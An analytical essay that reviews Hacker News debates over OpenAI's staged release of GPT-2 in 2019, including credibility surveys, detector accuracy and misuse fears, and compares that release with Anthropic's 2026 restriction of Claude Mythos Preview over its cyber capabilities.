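The first argument fails because OpenAI admitted in February that others could copy GPT-2, so a copy can't show that it was lying. When one user accused OpenAI of deliberately blurring the line between what was possible and what was affordable, another replied by quoting that admission.

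The joke about Microsoft is even weaker evidence. Microsoft invested five months after the announcement, and a company about to spend $1 billion could examine OpenAI's research for itself. The publicity may have helped, but OpenAI could have benefited from the staged release even if it had other reasons for it.

A user who worked in the field gave the best defence of OpenAI's good faith. The user wrote that GPT-2 might not be especially dangerous, but there was some chance that releasing it would do more harm than good. Somebody would probably build an unambiguously dangerous model one day, the user argued, so it made sense to practise careful release before then. Clark made much the same argument to MIT Technology Review, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence".

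This is a good reason for a rehearsal, but it makes the decision hard to criticise, because OpenAI can be defended as right if GPT-2 proves dangerous and as practising if it proves harmless. Anyone staging a rehearsal also has to say that it is one, or the public will believe the next warning less. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, but headline writers had not. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded OpenAI's intentions in the same article but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

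Other users were more troubled by OpenAI's change of direction than by its publicity. One quoted Elon Musk, who had said in 2015 that the purpose of OpenAI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would hold all the power. The user argued that OpenAI either thought governments could not copy GPT-2, which cast doubt on the fear it was founded on, or thought the public could not be trusted with such tools, which meant it had given up its founding purpose. Someone replied that Musk had left, and that OpenAI did not believe governments were unable to copy GPT-2.

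Musk's departure is a weak defence against the charge, since an organisation's purpose should outlast one founder. A better defence is that OpenAI could want AI to be widely available and still delay one model for a few months. But in February it had not promised to release the full version at all, and while it waited, the groups that could afford their own copy were the powerful ones Musk had worried about. Another user said that withholding GPT-2 might be right in general but incoherent for OpenAI.

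Users suggested, without evidence, that OpenAI might have had other motives, such as attracting talented people who would accept lower pay for a good cause, seeking influence over future regulation, or following the advice of nervous lawyers. The private actions of OpenAI's staff are more informative than the cost of a copy. They took the time to help an unknown student test his model, and friends of Bulatov's privately urged him to keep his weights closed. This is hard to reconcile with "just marketing". But a company that wanted to protect its lead might have acted the same way, so it doesn't prove that safety was the only reason.

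### Would fake comments fool only the gullible?

The copies showed who could get a model like GPT-2, but not what it would do to public debate, which users argued about at length. One user thought OpenAI's fear rested on contempt for ordinary people, because it assumed that most people copy whatever opinion they see most often and could be controlled by anyone able to produce fake opinions in bulk. The user said OpenAI was in effect claiming to have built "a mind control device" that didn't work on its own staff. The user doubted that people had voted for Brexit because of Twitter rather than their own experience or their friends and families, and added that anyone could already write lies and that GPT-2 was "merely a capability of scale".

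Some replied that this influence works on everyone, including clever people. One said that a person born in Greece 2,000 years ago would probably have accepted slavery. The first user rightly answered that upbringing and experience are much broader than anonymous comments. The effect of living in a society for decades is poor evidence for the effect of a week of fake tweets.

Another reply avoided this problem. The commenter had formed most of their opinions online, by comparing what different people said and reasoning about it. They said they would have become a different person if a flood of bad arguments had buried the good ones. On this account, fake comments harm even careful readers by hiding good arguments from them.

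One user, who had at first found OpenAI's caution amusing, came to agree with it over the following months for a related reason. The user pictured hundreds of automated accounts discussing a subject until there seemed to be a consensus, and a newspaper then reporting that thousands of people wanted an activist to resign. The bots would have to deceive only a few journalists, who treat the volume of comments as a sign of public opinion.

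So the fear doesn't depend on a gullible public, but OpenAI said little about how fake text would change votes or policies. The Cornell research in OpenAI's August follow-up measured whether readers found articles credible, not whether the articles changed their minds. One user, who had seen only trivial abuses of AI, asked where all the supposed ones were. Another replied that good fakes would go unnoticed. That is possible, but someone could give the same reply if there were no fakes at all.

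### Safe until proved dangerous?

With little evidence either way, users disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One thought OpenAI had a moral duty to satisfy itself that GPT-2 was safe before releasing it, and wondered why so many people on Hacker News wanted proof of danger before anyone withheld it. This user thought caution was worthwhile even if the model was harmless, because it would create a culture in which people consider safety before they publish. Another replied that nobody could prove GPT-2 safe or unsafe so early in the research, and that such fears would hold the field back, as regulators had held back genetics.

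Neither rule works if it requires proof. A developer who had to prove that a general-purpose text generator was safe would never release one, because nobody can list all its uses. If developers withheld a model only after someone proved it dangerous, the proof might come only from the damage. The first user's position is stronger as a rule about which mistake to risk, because OpenAI could end an unnecessary delay at any time but could not undo a release. Waiting also does harm, mainly to researchers and small companies without $50,000 to spare, and that harm grows every month.

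Staged release was a compromise between the two rules, but OpenAI could control only its own weights. When any one of several groups can release something, the group least worried about the danger decides for all of them, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse." Leahy held back because other people objected. Gokaslan and Cohen published because they judged that doing so would help defenders, and after that the public could have such a model whether or not OpenAI's standard of proof had been met.

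## How did users judge the decision after the full release?

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, along with the results of nine months of tests and monitoring. Hacker News users tried the model and said little about whether OpenAI had been right to wait. They argued about the delay far more in 2026, when machine-written text was common and Anthropic was restricting a model of its own.

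### What OpenAI had found

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found text from three versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full one.

According to Solaiman and colleagues, the survey had 200 respondents for each version, all from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person gave three ratings from 1 to 4. The credibility score rose by 0.65 from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million one, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model. The second increase was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, although a survey of this size could also miss a small real difference. Anyone who wanted to generate credible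 fake articles had therefore had access to most of GPT-2's ability to do so since August. This made it reasonable to expect little extra harm from the last release, but it didn't show that either version was harmless.

OpenAI also built a detector by training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. In a test on 5,000 samples of each, it recognised about 95% of the full model's output. It did worse on texts shorter than about 70 words. OpenAI thought 95% was too low for a detector used alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as records of an account's activity.

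Half of the test samples were machine-written, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be on a real forum. If 1 comment in 100 were machine-written, and the detector correctly classified 95% of each kind, then out of 10,000 comments it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five in six of the comments it flagged would be human-written.

Another partner, a terrorism and extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The retrained models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Detectors did poorly on this output, though they could still give an expert reason to be suspicious. The 95% figure therefore probably wouldn't hold against an opponent who had retrained the model.

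OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had seen no actual misuse, and it admitted that it could not know about every threat. Before the full release, the public had only the smaller versions and, since August, the Brown students' copy, so nine months without visible misuse was mostly evidence about weaker models.

### Rust questions and an invented climber

Several websites soon let anyone type an opening for the full model to continue, and users filled much of the full-release thread with the results. One user asked whether borrow checking, a memory-safety feature of the programming language Rust, was unique to Rust. Instead of answering, GPT-2 produced a list of questions and answers about a software library, with an invented link to the library's code. The user was "not impressed at all". Another user found the text meaningless but hard to recognise as such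 at a glance, and wondered whether websites built to attract search traffic would soon consist of it.

Another user posted a made-up biography of a climber called Jain Kim, who had supposedly climbed five 8,000-metre peaks in the Swiss Alps in 24 hours, and asked whether non-climbers could tell that it was fake. Others quickly pointed out that the Alps have no peak that high and that the text put K2 in two places at two different heights. But one reader admitted noticing that the passage needed checking and not bothering to check it. Such inattention is a more realistic danger than a perfect forgery, since few people read a forum as carefully as users who already know that a machine wrote the text.

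Nobody in the stored copy of the thread argued at any length about whether OpenAI should have waited, perhaps because a comparable model had been public since August. The longest argument was about OpenAI's code, and it ran to the end of the thread. One user complained about single-letter variable names and missing comments, others replied that this was normal in machine learning, and an OpenAI employee defended the code as well written.

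Users discussed misuse. One accepted that a model with a score of 6.91 would not be good enough for fake news, but thought even the smaller versions were good enough for astroturfing because it needs only short comments, as Zelikman had also argued. The user expected real people to then reply and keep the discussion going, and pointed to a Reddit forum written entirely by GPT-2 bots, where long posts wandered into nonsense but short comments looked real. Someone replied that companies use software to measure public feeling from comments, so bots could also mislead analysts and journalists who never read them.

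This argument points to a gap in OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI was reassured by the credibility score, but the score didn't show whether short comments would pass as human, and the detector was weakest on short texts. The argument also counts against staged release, though the user didn't say so. If small models were good enough for astroturfing, then by May OpenAI had already published one that would do.

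Users were less impressed by the Middlebury experiment. One explained that the researchers had compared the most distinctive words and topics in each model's output, which tests whether the text resembles its source but not whether it persuades anyone. Another argued that propaganda has failed if it only tells people what they already believe. Someone replied that it can still stir up supporters, or change which issues they find urgent.

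One user expected models to write essays good enough to hand in, leading to a new kind of cheating. Others thought this was very far off, and one said it would probably require human-level general intelligence. They turned out to be wrong within a few years, and cheating became one of the main complaints in the 2026 threads.

### Warning, pretext or sales pitch?

When surprisetalk posted an old Slate article in April 2026, users connected it with Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Many treated both OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements as advertising. SilverSlash wanted someone to compile OpenAI's scares, from GPT-2 to an early image generator, and complained that leading models from three companies had just spent a day failing to fix a simple bug that SilverSlash then fixed by hand in about 20 minutes. jauntywundrkind argued that critics who accept a company's account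 of its own power end up doing some of its advertising.

According to buremba, a model is too dangerous until a competitor releases a better one. GPT-2 roughly fits this pattern, because OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that others had released larger language models since August. But a company sincerely worried about the danger might do the same, because withholding a model protects few people once similar ones are public.

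In AbuAssar's June thread, oathvz asked what a company could say about danger that users would accept as genuine, and nullc answered that it could delete its models and dissolve itself. Another user, minimaxir, had no objection to safety reports or limited releases, only to companies justifying them by saying that a model might be dangerous. This is an odd distinction, because explaining possible harms is one of the main purposes of a safety report, as aesthesia pointed out. If every warning counts as marketing, people have to judge the danger from evidence about the model itself, and few users in either thread did.

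A more specific suspicion was that safety was a pretext for keeping the weights closed. In April, bertmuthalaly suggested that citing safety let OpenAI keep a commercial advantage "while claiming a benevolent purpose". Zetaphor replied that OpenAI needed no excuse, because no company has to publish its weights. But OpenAI's name and reputation did give it a reason to want one. Still, it published GPT-2 in full after nine months, which doesn't fit well with a plan to keep the model for profit. The charge fits OpenAI's later releases better. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, the next model, and Zetaphor noted that it took six years to publish the weights of another large language model.

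Grimblewald tried to reconcile the two sides by arguing that OpenAI's researchers had raised reasonable concerns, which "marketing charlatans like Altman" had exaggerated. This is partly right, as the 2019 headlines were much stronger than the announcement. But the case for blaming Sam Altman is weak, because he was not yet OpenAI's chief executive, and nsmog767 noticed that the Slate article didn't mention him. Grimblewald was probably judging Altman's role in 2019 by his later reputation, as stackghost did in June.

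Other users thought that later events had proved OpenAI right. johnfn recalled everyone laughing at the company in 2019 and found it strange that people were still laughing after "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content, had flooded every platform. raincole agreed, quoting OpenAI's prediction that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online. When nradov objected that most online content had always been bad, TehCorwiz replied that making it used to take a person time.

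Some of this credits OpenAI with warnings it never made. In June, throwaw12 listed harms that had supposedly vindicated the company, including expensive memory chips, students' homework, cheating in job interviews and mass emailing. The first three were not among the four misuses OpenAI had named, though mass emailing is closer to what it described. minimaxir said nobody in 2019 had foreseen how language models would develop, but the user who worried about essays in the full-release thread had foreseen part of it.

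### How similar was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April, adi_kurian objected that the two cases were "not equivalent", because OpenAI had only thought it too dangerous to publish GPT-2's weights. Anthropic was refusing general access to a model that customers would have used over the internet. The companies were taking different risks, but the effect was the same for an ordinary user in February 2019, since OpenAI offered the public no other way to use the full GPT-2.

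| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | The full model's weights | General access to a hosted model |
| Main danger | Deceptive text in large quantities | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Could the company undo a release? | No | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Could defenders remove the weakness? | Hardly | Often, by repairing the software |

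Anthropic therefore had less reason than OpenAI to fear an irreversible mistake, and more reason to expect a delay to help. Software companies can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, so the restriction resembled the responsible disclosure OpenAI claimed to be practising in 2019.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners for defensive work instead of staging its release, and attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The company said it did not plan to release the model generally, but hoped to offer similar models once it had safeguards that could block dangerous outputs. Willison, a software developer who quotes the statement, found the risks credible and the trade-off reasonable.

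In June, wongarsu complained that the newly released Claude Fable 5 kept handing security reviews to a weaker model. A developer can control how its model is used in this way only while the weights stay secret. Solaiman recalls in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

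The danger was also easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after AbuAssar's thread opened, distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

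Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype".

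Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security specialists thought the public reaction was overblown. This is weak evidence about the danger of a general release, because Anthropic had not made one. One would expect a month without disaster whether the model was harmless or the restriction was working.

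minimaxir thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine text would do, than in 2026, when people understood language models better. That's a reasonable defence of OpenAI, but it works less well against Anthropic. Experience with spam and homework says little about a model's ability to break into computers, and on that subject Anthropic had better evidence than OpenAI ever had about GPT-2.

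The objection that others will catch up applies to both GPT-2 and Mythos. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer believed anyone could keep hacking abilities like those of Mythos from malicious users. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if programmers use it to repair software. In June, RandomGerm4n objected on grounds of fairness, which better evidence of danger would not address. The user argued that companies train these models on the public's writing and code, and that giving access only to selected groups is worse than selling it to everyone.

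### Three claims that users confused

Users who thought later events had settled the debate often conflated three claims that each need their own evidence: that GPT-2 did harm, that text generators in general have done harm, and that withholding GPT-2 reduced the harm.

The threads contain very little evidence for the claim that GPT-2 was misused. In April, phire recalled that it could, with some effort, produce endless pages good enough to fool a search engine, and a person for a few paragraphs. But nobody in either thread named a fraud or a political campaign that had used it. Some use may have gone unnoticed, especially in short comments, but the claim remains unproven.

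The second claim has much more support, though mostly from examples. When nonethewiser asked in June what the "astronomical" social damage was, users mentioned cheating students, online scams and a relaunch of the news site Digg that had closed because it couldn't keep bots out. FabCH cited an AI image of the US president as Jesus, which the president had posted himself. qurren had more or less stopped posting photographs because viewers accused real ones of being AI. Zelikman had predicted this loss of trust for written comments, but it happened with pictures, which GPT-2 could not make.

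nonethewiser then asked for even a rough figure. stanmancan thought the damage nearly impossible to evaluate so soon. Another user said that machines were producing content at 100 or 1,000 times the human rate, but gave no source. A reliable count of machine-written pages would support the second claim only in part, because it would measure quantity and not harm. It would also be hard to make. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would find 5% machine text in a library of books from 1950. Researchers can correct for a known error rate, but the rate changes with the subject, the length of the text and the model that wrote it.

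Records of AI use in influence campaigns would be better evidence of harm, because they would at least show that somebody meant to deceive, though not whether any reader changed their mind. Neither kind of figure from 2025 or 2026 could show what GPT-2 did, because spammers and propagandists now have far better models.

SpicyLemonZest thought withholding GPT-2 had been "clearly a reasonable call", but also that society had coped with fakes much better than people expected. Convincing compromising images of anyone had become available for $5, and the user thought this had hardly mattered.

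The third claim needs an example of something that went better because the full weights came out in November instead of February. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners time for research, but OpenAI released its detector for the full model together with the model, so websites got no head start from it. A nine-month delay in 2019 also could not have done much about the slop of 2026, most of which must come from later models. Macha noted in June that people can do the same damage with a model they reach through a website, without having its weights.

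Clark himself later identified timing as the weak point. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasts to the traders' saying that "the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent". Someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to predict when. A warning may be useful years early, but delaying a release by a few months helps only if the danger is close.

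In April, the user jjcm offered a different defence, arguing that GPT-2 had been dangerous "not in itself" but because it was the first to show how far such models could go. Someone in June likewise blamed GPT-2 for starting a race to build ever stronger AI, which minimaxir denied. If jjcm was right, withholding the weights could not have contained the danger, because OpenAI had shown what a larger model could do when it published the paper and the unicorn story in February.
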